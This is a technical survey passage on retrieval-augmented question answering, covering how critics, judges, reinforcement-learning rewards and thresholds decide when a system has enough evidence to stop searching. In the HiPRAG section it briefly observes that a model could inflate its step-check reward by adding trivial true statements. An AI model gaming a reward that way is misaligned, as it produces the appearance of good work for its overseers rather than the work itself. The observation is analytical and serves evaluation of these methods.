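### Labels based on correct answers

SIM-RAG's labels record whether a draft answer was correct, not whether the retrieved text supported it. The critic therefore learns the model-based kind of sufficiency described earlier, which also counts retrieval as sufficient when the model remembered the answer or guessed it correctly.

The labels can also be too strict. If the practice procedure compares answers literally, it labels "Daegu, South Korea" as "reject", and the critic might learn to trigger more searches when the answer only needs different wording.

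### Is self-critique worse than a separate critic?

Yang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could critique its own answers by replacing the lite critic, a much smaller Flan-T5, with a prompt asking GPT-4 to judge each draft. The results were similar on TriviaQA but substantially worse on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 accepted too many wrong answers. This matters more on multi-hop questions, where more of the drafts are wrong.

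Flan-T5 had trained on thousands of labelled drafts while GPT-4 had only instructions, so this isn't a clean test of self-critique. Flan-T5 may have succeeded because of that training, not because it was a separate model. Telling these explanations apart would require training the answering model on the same labels, or prompting a second large model to judge GPT-4's drafts. The result is also from a 2023 model, and current models may be better judges of their own answers.

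*A Reproducibility Study of Metacognitive Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková, 2026) compares SIM-RAG with MetaRAG, which relies mainly on prompted self-critique. In MetaRAG, a small question-answering model also answers each question. If its answer differs enough from the main model's, the system checks whether the main model knows enough, whether the passages support the answer, and whether the reasoning contains common errors. It then searches again or revises the reasoning. Unlike SIM-RAG, MetaRAG can respond to a misread passage without another search.

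With ordinary retrieval, SIM-RAG usually did better than MetaRAG and cost less. For 500 HotpotQA questions with GPT-3.5, MetaRAG cost about $38 in total and made 15 model calls per question, while SIM-RAG cost about $21 and made 6.5 calls per question. Searching only once per question cost about $1.30 in total.

MetaRAG's results also depended heavily on how much agreement it required before accepting an answer. On 500 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková lowered this threshold from 0.4 to 0.2. Searches fell from 2.8 to 1.2 per question, and exact match rose from 33.4% to 38.1%. The higher threshold may have led the system to add distractors or revise correct answers. At 0.1, exact match fell to 35.4%, so too little checking also reduced accuracy.

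Its two main tests of the evidence often gave different results. On the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions that needed a search, the language model judged the documents sufficient for 33.6%, while an entailment model found support for the answer in 72.9%. The tests differ in that only the second starts from a proposed answer, but the gap suggests that a model may fail to recognise useful evidence until it has worked out how the facts fit together.

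### When another component changes

A critic trained on one system's drafts may not work with another system. Yang and colleagues warn that SIM-RAG's critic may need retraining if someone replaces or substantially updates the answering model or the retriever. Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková found signs of this when they added a *reranker*, a model that reorders the search results and passes on only the best. They used a released SIM-RAG critic with 2 billion parameters. The table shows exact-match scores in percent with Llama 3.3 as the answering model.

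| System and dataset | No reranker | BGE reranker | RankGPT reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIM-RAG, HotpotQA | 43.1 | 21.4 | 18.7 |
| MetaRAG, HotpotQA | 41.5 | 43.6 | 46.7 |
| SIM-RAG, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 38.3 | 14.5 | 12.8 |
| MetaRAG, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 29.0 | 35.5 | 38.9 |

MetaRAG improved with the rerankers, so the reordered passages were probably not worse. Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková suggest that SIM-RAG's critic had adapted to one retrieval setup and that the rerankers changed its input too much. They don't report how often the critic accepted or rejected drafts, so this explanation is untested. SIM-RAG's HotpotQA score barely changed with GPT-3.5, which is hard to explain if reranked passages alone had impaired the critic.

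Other evidence also suggests that the critic transfers poorly. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (Luo, 2026) used a released SIM-RAG critic with Search-R1, and the critic made eight correct answers wrong and corrected none. Having to repeat the practice and training could be a serious drawback for a company that often changes its model or search engine, since each time the answering model has to draft an answer for every question in every round.

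### S2G-RAG and the missing fact

S2G-RAG (Li et al., ACL 2026) uses a judge that reads the question and the evidence so far, but no draft answer. If the evidence is insufficient, the judge lists what is missing as one or more *gap items*, each with four fields: the kind of gap, the person or thing it concerns, the missing property, and a short description.

The system makes the next query by adding the second and third fields of the first gap item to the original question. The table shows how this might work for *Parasite*.

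| Searches so far | Verdict | Missing fact | Words added to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | insufficient | The film's director | Parasite 2019 film director |
| 1 | insufficient | The director's birthplace | Bong Joon Ho birthplace |
| 2 | sufficient | none | none |

Each search returns six documents. A language model receives their sentences as a numbered list and selects the useful ones by number, prioritizing those that fill the gap. The system then adds them to its evidence.

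To train the judge, Li and colleagues ran the system on HotpotQA-style training questions for four rounds and saved the evidence after each one. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each saved set as sufficient or insufficient and described any gaps, using only the evidence in that set. The researchers discarded labels that were badly formatted or clearly conflicted with the known supporting pages. They used the remaining 2,804 examples, about half of them sufficient, to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The judge therefore learns from another model's assessment of the text, whereas SIM-RAG's critic learns from whether the answers were right.

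The table gives exact match in percent, with Llama 3 8B writing the answers and BM25 as the retriever.

| System | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 55.7 | 20.6 | 26.4 |
| IRCoT | 56.9 | 28.6 | 23.5 |
| SIM-RAG | 70.7 | 32.7 | 34.1 |
| S2G-RAG | 72.0 | 43.3 | 41.7 |

S2G-RAG's advantage over SIM-RAG was small on TriviaQA and much larger on the multi-hop sets, where a precise second query matters more. But the SIM-RAG scores match those in Yang and colleagues' paper, so differences in prompts or the number of documents may explain part of the gap. With E5, a retriever that compares vectors, S2G-RAG scored 42.0% on HotpotQA. RAG-Critic, which identifies the type of error in an answer and chooses a correction, scored 40.0%.

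### Which parts of S2G-RAG matter?

Li and colleagues tested the system on HotpotQA with one part removed at a time. Exact match fell from 43.3% to 27.5% without the judge, to 39.2% with an untrained judge, and to 39.5% with full documents in place of selected sentences.

Removing the judge also removed the gap items that guide each query, so the 15.8-point loss doesn't isolate the value of knowing when to stop. Worse queries probably account for much of it. The small loss with an untrained judge supports this, since even an untrained model can often tell that the system has found a director but not his birthplace.

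The fixed fields themselves helped only a little. Exact match was 41.5% when the judge described the gap in ordinary language instead. Adding two gap items to the query rather than one gave 42.3%, and adding three gave 43.0%, so searching for one missing fact at a time worked as well as searching for several.

Selecting sentences seems to have limited the harm from further retrieval. When Li and colleagues allowed up to five rounds, accuracy rose over the first few and then levelled off. It changed little when they retrieved from 2 to 20 documents per round. Summaries written by a language model had an exact match of 36.9%, worse than selected sentences, perhaps because they left out details that later rounds needed. Selection also cut the average time per question from 1.96 to 1.61 seconds, although a single search took only 0.38 seconds.

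The judge rarely stopped the search too soon, but it could have caused many redundant searches. Li and colleagues compared its labels with whether the system had found all the Wikipedia pages that HotpotQA lists as supporting the answer. In 6.44% of cases, the judge labeled the evidence sufficient when a page was missing, and in 31.60% it labeled the evidence insufficient when the system had found every page.

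Some of these apparent errors may have been correct decisions. The judge sees only the selected sentences, so finding the right page doesn't help if the key sentence was left out. Conversely, a page that HotpotQA doesn't list may contain the missing fact.

### Comparing a verdict with a named gap

If the verdict is only "reject," the answering model still has to work out what to search for. Naming the missing fact, such as Bong's birthplace, gives it the next query. This also makes the system easier to inspect, because a person can see what it was looking for and check whether the next passage supplied it.

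In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the question was whom the toxicologist Fredric Rieders testified against, given that the person had killed as many as 60 patients and was serving three life terms in Florence, Colorado. The first gap was the person's name, and a search produced Michael Swango. The judge then flagged the lack of evidence about his sentence. A second search confirmed the sentence, and the system answered correctly. A simpler check might have accepted Swango's name after the first search, and the answer would have been correct but less well supported.

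A judge can also name the wrong gap. Another question asks for a national historic district near a village in Philipstown, New York. The system found two villages but not the reference answer, the Valhalla Highlands Historic District. In both the third and fourth rounds, the judge listed as missing the location of the Fish and Fur Club, a building in one of the villages. This resembles the query drift described earlier, but the gap items make it easy to see where the search went wrong.

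The judge never called that evidence sufficient, but the system answered "Cold Spring Historic District" anyway because it always answers once it reaches its search limit. *CANOPY* (2026), a system for questions about text and images, has a critic that likewise names a missing fact and writes the next query. That system also answers at the limit without a final check. According to the paper, neither the critic's approval nor reaching the limit guarantees that the evidence is complete. When a fact is still missing, a system could tell the user what it failed to find, but neither of these does.

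It is hard to say how much of S2G-RAG's gain over SIM-RAG comes from naming gaps, since the two systems also differ in their training labels and in how they store evidence. In the closest comparison, Luo found that training a judge for Search-R1 to name gaps, instead of only giving a verdict, cut its wrong decisions to stop from 99 to 24.

S2G-RAG's judge names gaps in the evidence before the answering model writes anything, so it can't catch an answer that misreads sufficient evidence. SIM-RAG's critic checks the draft and the reasons given for it, so it might catch that "Los Angeles" is the birthplace of the wrong director. A system could use a judge to direct the searches and a critic to check the final answer, but this would add a model call for each draft.

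## Training a search model to know when to stop

Researchers can train the search model itself to stop at the right time instead of adding a separate critic. They mostly use reinforcement learning, as in Search-R1, so what the model learns depends on what the reward measures.

### Why a reward for the right answer gives no reason to stop

A common form of reinforcement learning, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each question several times and compares each attempt with the others:

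advantage = (reward − the group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training strengthens the choices in attempts with a positive advantage and weakens those in attempts with a negative one.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and a model makes four attempts at the *Parasite* question. Two attempts correctly answer "Daegu", one after two searches and the other after five, and two wrongly answer "Seoul". The rewards have an average and a standard deviation of 0.5, so both right attempts have an advantage of 1. Training therefore encourages the three extra searches as strongly as the two that found the answer. If extra searches occasionally correct a wrong answer, the model earns the most reward by making them on every question.

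This helps explain why redundant searches rose to about half of all searches when Tang and colleagues trained a model by rewarding only its final answer. By step 50, the model was searching in almost every attempt. In later tests, all three models trained this way searched on every question they could have answered from memory.

This kind of reward may also discourage abstention, as Kalai and colleagues argue. *EchoSpec* (2026) reports that, on questions whose evidence the researchers had deleted, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's abstention rate fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% within 100 steps of Search-R1 training. Because this result compares the same model before and after training, it supports their argument better than Search-R1's low abstention rate alone.

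### Why a fixed charge per search can backfire

To reduce over-searching, Tang and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount from the model's reward for each search it made. The number of searches fell sharply, but accuracy was lower than with the final-answer reward, and training collapsed at around step 250.

For example, suppose each search reduces the reward by 0.1, and a model is right 20% of the time without searching and 45% of the time after three searches. Its average reward is 0.20 without searching and 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 with three searches, so training favours answering from memory, although this more than halves accuracy. The problem probably worsens as training continues, because a model that rarely searches gets little practice at using what it finds.

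With a penalty of 0.05, searching would have scored higher in this example. Tang and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that a badly chosen fixed penalty can fail, not that every fixed penalty does.

A uniform penalty also doesn't account for differences between questions, which change during training. The share of questions that the model could answer without searching nearly doubled. This makes a fixed list of questions that need a search less useful, although it doesn't explain the collapse, since a model that knows more should need fewer searches. When Tang and colleagues drew up such a list before training, their final method scored 42.8% instead of 45.8%.

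### How SAAS chooses which searches to penalise

SAAS, Tang and colleagues' method, repeatedly tests what the model can do without searching. For each training question, the model makes four attempts with search turned off and four in which it can search up to five times. Let n₀ be the number of right answers without search and n₁ the number with it. In an attempt with N searches, the penalty for a right answer is as follows:

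| Result | Classification | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| n₀ is 2 or more | No search needed | 0.05 × N |
| n₀ is 0 and n₁ is at least 1 | Search needed | 0.05 × max(0, N − N_min) |
| Anything else | Undetermined | 0 |

N_min is the fewest searches in any successful attempt with search turned on. The reward is

R = F1 − penalty if the answer is fully correct (F1 = 1), and R = F1 otherwise.

A wrong answer therefore gains nothing from using fewer searches. Oddly, a fully correct answer after five unnecessary searches earns 0.75, less than an incomplete answer with an F1 of 0.8.

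Training has two stages. In the first, the reward is F1 alone, so that the model can learn to search well. The second adds the penalties, once accuracy on a separate set of questions stops improving. When Tang and colleagues applied the penalties from the start, the model made only 0.95 searches per question, but its accuracy was 40.9%.

Suppose all four attempts at the *Parasite* question without search fail, and three of the four with search succeed. Then the question needs a search, and N_min is 2.

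| Searches | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seoul | 0 | −1.72 |
| 2 | Daegu | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 3 | Daegu | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| 5 | Daegu | 0.85 | 0.37 |

SAAS calculates advantages for the four attempts with search separately from those without it. Even the attempt with five searches has a positive advantage, because it scores higher than the wrong answer. Training pushes the model mainly towards right answers and, to a lesser extent, towards fewer searches.

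If two of the attempts without search had produced "Daegu", the question would have counted as needing no search, and the three right answers in the table would have earned 0.90, 0.85 and 0.75. If exactly one had, the question would have counted as undetermined, and all three answers would have earned 1.

### What SAAS saves and what it costs

The table shows averages over seven question sets for versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters. It includes HiPRAG (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a method that rewards individual steps.

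| Training method | 3B accuracy | 3B searches | 7B accuracy | 7B searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer reward only | 46.5% | 2.26 | 50.2% | 2.94 |
| HiPRAG | 43.6% | 1.89 | 49.8% | 2.19 |
| SAAS | 45.8% | 1.13 | 48.7% | 0.97 |

With the smaller model, SAAS was more accurate than HiPRAG and made fewer searches. With the larger one, it made fewer than half as many searches but was 1.1 points less accurate. The fairest comparison is with the first row, because Tang and colleagues trained those models themselves with the same F1 reward. Compared with that row, SAAS cut searches by between half and two-thirds and lost 0.7 to 1.5 points of accuracy. With a newer 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy similarly fell from 53.6% to 52.8% as the number of searches fell from 2.21 to 1.25.

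Accuracy fell more on multi-hop questions than it did on average. For the 7B model, it fell from 57.6% to 53.6% on HotpotQA, from 49.2% to 45.9% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 25.3% to 22.6% on MuSiQue. On the three single-hop sets, it changed by less than a point. Most of the searches that SAAS cuts on simple questions seem to have been unnecessary, but it also cuts some useful searches on harder questions.

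Small differences between these scores may be due to chance. When Tang and colleagues required three successes without search instead of two before classifying a question as needing no search, accuracy fell from 45.8% to 43.7%. The stricter requirement penalises fewer searches, so there is no obvious reason for it to lower accuracy, and variation between training runs could explain the drop.

It is also unclear how well SAAS teaches a model to stop once it has found the evidence. Tang and colleagues report that redundant searches fell from 15.4% to 6.3% of the 7B model's total, but they counted a search as redundant only if the model could answer the query from memory. If a model read that Bong was born in Daegu and then searched for his birthplace again, the second search would not be counted unless the model had known the answer beforehand.

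### Rewarding confident searches

*β-GRPO*, the method from *Search Wisely*, bases the reward partly on the model's confidence in its own search queries. The reward is 1 only if the answer is right and the model assigned a probability of at least 0.4 to every token in every query as it wrote it. If the model doesn't search, the answer only has to be right.

The researchers chose this signal after comparing several attempts at the same questions by four versions of Search-R1. In 10 of 16 comparisons, the attempts with more confident queries were more accurate, and in the other six there was no difference.

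A 3B version of Search-R1 reached an average exact match of 34.4% after further training with β-GRPO, compared with 30.9% after further training with the ordinary reward. Over-search fell only slightly, from 21.1% to 19.9% of searches, while errors in steps without a search fell more, from 42.0% to 34.7%. Most of the benefit seems to come from better decisions to search, and little from stopping sooner.

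A confident query isn't necessarily a useful one. In one of the paper's examples, the model copies a question about a football club's country almost word for word into its search query, with a confidence of 0.99. It could be just as confident in a redundant query. A confidence threshold may still discourage long searches indirectly, because each query is another chance to fall below it. If each query has an 80% chance of passing, three independent queries have a 51% chance of all passing.

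β-GRPO also failed when the researchers trained a model from scratch, because the model didn't learn to search effectively. They had to start from one that already could. SAAS's two-stage training addresses the same difficulty.

### Rewarding individual steps

HiPRAG divides each attempt into steps and checks each one. If a step includes a search, the model has to answer the query again without searching. If GPT-4.1 mini judges that the new answer matches the step's conclusion, the step counts as over-search. If a step does not include a search, GPT-5 mini checks its facts and logic, and any error counts as under-search.

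Let A be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, F be 1 if the output follows the required format and 0 if it doesn't, and g be the share of steps that pass their check. With the settings in the main experiments, the reward is

R = 0.8A + 0.2F + 0.4 × A × F × g.

A right answer in the right format earns a reward between 1.0 and 1.4, depending on g, the share of its steps that pass. If two of three steps pass, the reward is 1 + 0.4 × 2/3, or about 1.27. A wrong answer earns at most 0.2. A model could raise g by adding trivial true statements as extra steps, though Wu and colleagues don't report that this happened.

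They also tested each check separately with a 3B model. An answer counts as correct in this table if it contains the reference answer. The last two columns give the shares of search steps and non-search steps that failed their respective checks.

| Reward | Accuracy | Over-search | Under-search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and format only | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| With the over-search check | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
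| With the under-search check | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
| With both checks | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |

Nearly all the gain in accuracy came from teaching the model to search when it would otherwise make a mistake. Penalising over-search alone slightly lowered accuracy and increased under-search. (The over-search figures for this version match those for the full method on all seven question sets, which suggests a copying error, but the accuracy figures differ.)

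HiPRAG's headline result is a fall in over-search from more than 27% to 2.3%, but the higher figure comes from *Search Wisely*, which measured over-search differently. Under HiPRAG's own test, the same 7B model had an over-search rate of 5.2% when Wu and colleagues trained it without the step checks. With the checks, its accuracy rose from 61.2% to 67.2%.

The checks seem reliable. In a sample of 200 attempts, they agreed with human judgments on 98.3% of search steps and 95.6% of other steps. They took up about 13% of training time. Replacing both judges with 4-billion-parameter models lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points.

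HiPRAG has a different weakness as a way to teach a model when to stop. Its over-search check doesn't account for what the model has already retrieved, so a model that can't produce Bong's birthplace from its parameters can search for it three times without failing the check.

Other researchers' results also differ on how much HiPRAG searches. In Wu and colleagues' tests with a 3B model, it averaged 1.75 searches, compared with 2.45 for Search-R1. *AutoSearch* likewise found that HiPRAG searched less than Search-R1 on most tasks, but with noticeably lower accuracy. Tang and colleagues' 7B version of HiPRAG, however, searched more than Search-R1 and was more accurate. It also searched on every question it could have answered from memory. The number of searches evidently depends heavily on how researchers set up training and tests.

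### Sufficient evidence or a lucky guess?

SAAS, β-GRPO and HiPRAG can all give full credit for a right answer that the retrieved text doesn't support. In SAAS, a lucky guess can also change the standard for the other attempts. If the one-search attempt in the earlier example had guessed "Daegu" instead of "Seoul", N_min would have fallen from 2 to 1, and the four attempts would have earned 1.00, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80.

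Their advantages would be about 1.2, 0.5, −0.2 and −1.5. Training would encourage the guess most strongly and discourage the attempt that made a third search, although that search might have confirmed the answer. These advantages are large because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is small when every attempt is right.

A wrong guess still gets a large negative advantage when other attempts succeed, so training should discourage guesses that rarely work. Questions with few possible answers are a bigger problem. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses at random will be right in at least two of four attempts 69% of the time (11 cases out of 16). SAAS would then classify the question as needing no search and penalise every search the model makes.

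The smallest number of searches that led to a right answer therefore measures how much retrieval this model needed, not whether the context was sufficient. The 7B SAAS model averaged 0.96 searches per question on HotpotQA, where questions usually combine facts from two pages. One search returns three documents, which may cover both facts, and the model may remember facts it doesn't retrieve. Tang and colleagues don't report how often the retrieved text supported the right answers, so some of the reduction in searches could come from guesses.

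### Rewarding the evidence itself

He and colleagues give the model separate credit for finding sufficient evidence. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model makes the same check as in their error analysis, awarding 1 if the evidence and reasoning are enough to reach the reference answer and 0 if they aren't. The researchers show the judge the reference answer because, without it, a judge more often accepted insufficient evidence. The full reward is

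R = F1 + w × (0.6 × reasoning + 0.3 × sufficiency + 0.3 × revision).

The reasoning score covers logic, agreement with the documents and conciseness. The revision score is 1 if the model corrects a wrong first answer, −1 if it spoils a right one and 0 otherwise. The weight w at step t of T is

w = 1 / (1 + e^((t − 0.9T)/10)).

In a training run of 200 steps, w would be about 0.95 at step 150, 0.5 at step 180 and 0.12 at the end. The model would therefore learn to gather evidence first and focus on the answer later. A lucky guess would miss the sufficiency credit for most of training, while an attempt that found the evidence but misread it would still receive some. This distinction is useful because many of the earlier model's errors came from misusing sufficient evidence.

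Compared with ordinary GRPO, exact match with a 3B model rose from 36.4% to 41.0% on HotpotQA, from 46.4% to 52.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 16.2% to 19.4% on MuSiQue. The average number of searches over four question sets fell from 2.93 to 2.35. The sufficiency reward can't directly explain this drop, because it stays at 1 however long the model continues after finding the evidence. The preference for concise reasoning may have contributed to the drop.

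Without the sufficiency reward, exact match on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell to 41.4%, lower than with ordinary GRPO. This result may overstate the value of the reward alone, because the full method also uses the sufficiency score to give harder questions more weight and to penalise inconsistent attempts. The judge can still count facts from the model's memory as evidence, as in the error analysis.

Java, Koundinyan and colleagues (2025), in *FrugalRAG*, reward the model for stopping at the right round. They use questions with known supporting documents and find the first round, h, at which the model has retrieved enough of them. Stopping exactly then earns the highest reward. If the model stops late, they calculate

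Δ = (rounds used − h) / maximum rounds,

and the reward is log((1 − Δ)/Δ), within fixed limits. With a maximum of six rounds and h = 2, the reward is about 1.6 for stopping after three rounds, 0 after five and −0.7 after six. An attempt that never finds enough of the documents can't earn a positive reward for its stopping decision, even if the final answer would be right.

They first trained their 7B model to search widely, using 1,000 examples, most of which left out the option to stop. The stopping reward then cut its searches on HotpotQA from 5.99 to 2.05 per question, while accuracy rose from 67.7% to 68.5%. On MuSiQue, searches fell from 5.93 to 3.02 per question and accuracy rose from 30.1% to 33.7%.

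Much of this saving was possible without reinforcement learning. A model trained only to imitate attempts with natural stopping points scored 67.7% on HotpotQA, averaging 2.07 searches, and 29.8% on MuSiQue, averaging 3.25. The stopping reward was more useful on the harder questions. Its main drawback is that someone has to identify the supporting documents in advance, and a different page with the same facts may earn no credit.

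*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) describes another approach, in which the model records facts as it finds them. It receives rewards for new information and penalties for repeated searches. If it answers without recording any facts, its final reward is zero, even when the answer is right. This discourages guessing without evidence, but recording a single fact is enough to satisfy the rule.

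### Larger models and longer searches

The published results for SAAS, β-GRPO, HiPRAG and the method of He and colleagues come from models with at most 7 billion parameters. Larger models may respond differently to training, partly because they store more facts. With a larger model, SAAS would class more questions as needing no search. That would save time on stable facts, but because the training answers stay fixed, it could also teach the model to rely on facts that later change.

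Java and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter version of Search-R1, trained with a final-answer reward, on BrowseComp-Plus, where questions often need long searches. It made only 1.69 searches per question and answered 11.1% correctly. Their own 7B model, trained on HotpotQA, made 7.95 searches per question and answered 20.5% correctly. A final-answer reward therefore doesn't always lead to over-retrieval, and a model that learned to stop on easier questions may stop too early on hard ones.

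In the same test, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answered 14.1% of questions correctly with 1.87 searches at its lowest reasoning setting, and 35.1% with 23.87 searches at its highest. Some of this gain probably comes from the extra reasoning rather than the extra searches, but a penalty that kept the model to two searches would clearly be a poor choice here.

*LexiHorizon* (2026) rewards long-search agents for searching more, because they may have to try many wordings before they find the evidence. The bonus is capped, and an attempt receives it only if its answer earns some credit. A separate penalty discourages repetition. SAAS's rule is almost the opposite, which suits its training questions because they usually need a few searches at most.

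The training documents also matter. *EchoSpec* tested three search agents while varying the number of pages that repeated the same claim. The agents reached the primary evidence in 53–72% of attempts with one such page, but in only 20–31% with eight, because the repeated pages filled the search results and the agents stopped early. The paper argues that ordinary training collections never reward an agent for searching past such repetition, so a model cannot learn from them that several matching pages may still be insufficient evidence.

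## Turning a sufficiency score into a decision to answer, search or abstain

A judge or critic usually outputs a score, which the stopping policy compares with a threshold. The policy can be poor even if the judge scores evidence well, because the search ends at the first score above the threshold, before any later evidence is scored.

### Why the first high score matters most

The table applies a threshold of 0.8 to the *Parasite* question, with invented scores.

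| Searches so far | Score | Possible answer | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | Seoul (wrong) | Searches |
| 1 | 0.82 | Seoul (wrong) | Stops and returns "Seoul" |
| 2 | 0.95 | Daegu (right) | Never gets this far |

The judge gave its highest score to the only state that yields the right answer, so it would get a perfect score on a ranking test for this question, but the system still answers wrongly. A threshold of 0.9 would fix this case. On another question, however, the states that yield the right answer might never score above 0.85, and the system would search until it reached its limit.

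Each extra check is another chance to stop by mistake. If a judge wrongly accepts insufficient evidence 10% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false stop rises from 10% with one check to about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴) with four. The real figure would probably be lower, because each context contains the previous one, so the mistakes are related. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) describes the same problem in optimisation software. Its remedy is to choose the threshold using complete runs, so that the error rate covers all the checks in a run together.

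### When another search is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the current answer is right, r the chance that another search would correct a wrong answer, and d the chance that it would spoil a right one. If c is the cost of a search as a fraction of the value of a right answer, the search is worth making when

(1 − p)r − pd > c.

Suppose r is 0.25, d is 0.05 and c is 0.02. If p is 0.4, the expected gain is 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.13, which exceeds c, so the system should search. If p is 0.9, the expected gain is 0.025 − 0.045 = −0.02, so searching would do harm even if c were zero. The system should stop searching once p reaches (r − c)/(r + d), or about 0.77.

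A single threshold for p is ideal only if r and d are the same for every question. If the collection doesn't contain the missing fact, r is close to zero, and another search is pointless however low p is. The formula also accounts for only the next search. On a three-hop question, that search may find a necessary link, but the answer would become right only after the following one.

Park, Cho and Lee (2025) account for later searches in *Stop-RAG* by comparing the value of stopping now with the value of continuing. They ran a system for ten rounds on each training question and averaged the F1 scores of eight answers after each round. The value of stopping is the current round's average, and the value of continuing is based on the best average in any later round. They trained a small network to predict both values from the question and the retrieved documents.

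Suppose the averages for the *Parasite* question are 0.1 after one search, 0.9 after two and 0.6 after three. After one search, continuing is worth 0.9 and stopping 0.1, so the system continues. After two, stopping is worth 0.9 and continuing 0.6, so it stops.

Compared with always searching ten times, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's exact match from 34.5% to 36.8% on MuSiQue, from 51.0% to 52.4% on HotpotQA and from 64.9% to 68.2% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The average number of rounds fell to 8.6 on MuSiQue and 5.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Asking the model itself when to stop saved slightly more rounds but hardly changed accuracy.

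The method did little to help CoRAG, whose answering model was trained on a fixed number of rounds. Exact match on HotpotQA fell from 55.0% to 54.7%. Park and colleagues suggest that this training had made the model more resistant to distractors. If so, d in the formula above would be small, and stopping early would help little.

Their training values also use the later round with the best actual score. A working system can't know that score in advance, so the values probably overstate the benefit of continuing. The researchers tuned the final threshold on separate questions, which may correct some of this.

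After each retrieval, the system in *BELIEFRAG* (Pu, 2026) answers if it estimates the chance of a right answer at 0.5 or more. Otherwise, it estimates the chance that one more search would make the question answerable, based on the number of rounds so far, how much new information the last search added, and how sufficient the evidence looks. It searches again only if that chance is at least 0.10, and rewrites the query first if the last search added little.

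With gpt-oss-120b, Pu's system averaged 57.2% F1 over six datasets, compared with 55.5% for a fixed schedule of searches, and used 39% fewer tokens. Each dataset had only 100 questions, so the difference in F1 could be chance. On TriviaQA, the model scored 76.6% with no retrieval, higher than Pu's system (71.6%) or any other retrieval method. The system's rule applies only after a retrieval, so it can't prevent an unhelpful first search.

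### How much better stopping could help Search-R1

Luo measured what perfect stopping could achieve and how well a trained judge performed. The tests used the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model, which could search up to four times per question. In an exploratory audit of 200 HotpotQA questions, Luo used a separate prompt to generate an answer from the retrieved text at each stage. Search-R1 never saw these answers, so they didn't affect its searches.

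Of the 523 searches, 143 (27.3%) were made when the separate prompt could already produce the correct answer. These searches were wasted on 60 questions, where Search-R1's final answer was also right, and harmful on another 10, where it was wrong. Perfect stopping would have raised exact match from 46.5% to 51.5%, or could have removed a quarter of the searches without changing exact match. Both figures count lucky guesses as correct.

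Fixed search budgets gave the following results.

| Search budget | Exact match | Extra right answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.5% | – |
| 1 | 34.0% | 31 |
| 2 | 43.0% | 18 |
| 3 | 46.0% | 6 |
| 4 | 47.0% | 2 |

The last column is the number of answers the additional search corrected minus the number it spoiled. Raising the budget from three to four added two right answers for up to 200 more searches, so it makes sense only if one more right answer justifies up to 100 searches. Using its own stopping decisions, Search-R1 averaged 2.6 searches and had almost the same accuracy as with a budget of four.

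A second experiment, with a lower starting accuracy, shows the first-crossing problem in practice. Luo trained a judge to label evidence as sufficient or insufficient. Its average precision, a measure of how well it ranked the states where stopping was right above the others, rose from 0.732 to 0.828. Yet exact match fell from 36.5% to 31.5%, because the judge's score crossed the threshold too early, cutting average searches from 2.64 to 1.43. A judge also trained to name the missing facts, as in S2G-RAG, stopped less often, and the system averaged 2.39 searches with an exact match of 35.5%.

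### The 800-question test

For the main test, Luo trained a 2-billion-parameter judge of this second kind on 3,009 states from 900 other questions, and fixed its threshold before testing it on 800 new ones.

| Measure | Search-R1 alone | With the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 44.875% | 44.25% |
| Total searches | 2,081 | 2,004 |

The judge cut searches by 77 (3.70%) and lowered exact match by 0.625 percentage points, within the two-point loss Luo had set in advance as acceptable. Six right answers became wrong and one wrong answer became right, a net loss of one right answer for about every 15 searches saved. This is a poor trade unless searches are expensive or mistakes matter little.

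The judge stopped the search early on 69 questions. Of these stops, 27 (39%) were unsafe, meaning that the separate prompt could not yet produce the right answer. Most unsafe stops didn't turn a right answer into a wrong one, often because Search-R1 would have been wrong anyway. The judge stopped safely on only 42 of the 294 questions where a safe early stop was possible.

Luo used 100 validation questions to choose a threshold at which at least 90% of the judge's decisions to stop were right. But the judge stopped in only 11 of the states in that set, 10 of them correctly. A standard 95% confidence interval for 10 out of 11 runs from about 62% to 98%, and in the main test 62% of the decisions to stop were right. A much larger validation set would have given a more precise estimate of the risk.

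The SIM-RAG critic did worse. On 200 questions, it spoiled eight right answers, which lowered exact match by four points. Luo treats this result as exploratory because the critic was trained on a different model's drafts and a different kind of search.

A threshold can also stop working when the questions or sources change. Pu found that the median raw score for whether a question was answerable differed by up to 0.35 between datasets. Adjusting the scores on HotpotQA reduced the gap to 0.05 across all six datasets. But when the evidence came from web snippets instead of Wikipedia, the chance that a state with a right answer outscored one with a wrong answer fell from 0.775 to 0.651. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the scores are worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

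Luo is the sole author and tested only one search model on one dataset. The results also leave out the compute needed to run the judge, which could easily exceed the compute saved by a 3.70% cut in searches.

### Stopping when the answer repeats

*TASR* (Kieback, Amadasun and colleagues, 2026) stops retrieving when the model gives the same answer twice in a row and that answer's estimated chance of being right is above 0.25. This rule needs no trained judge.

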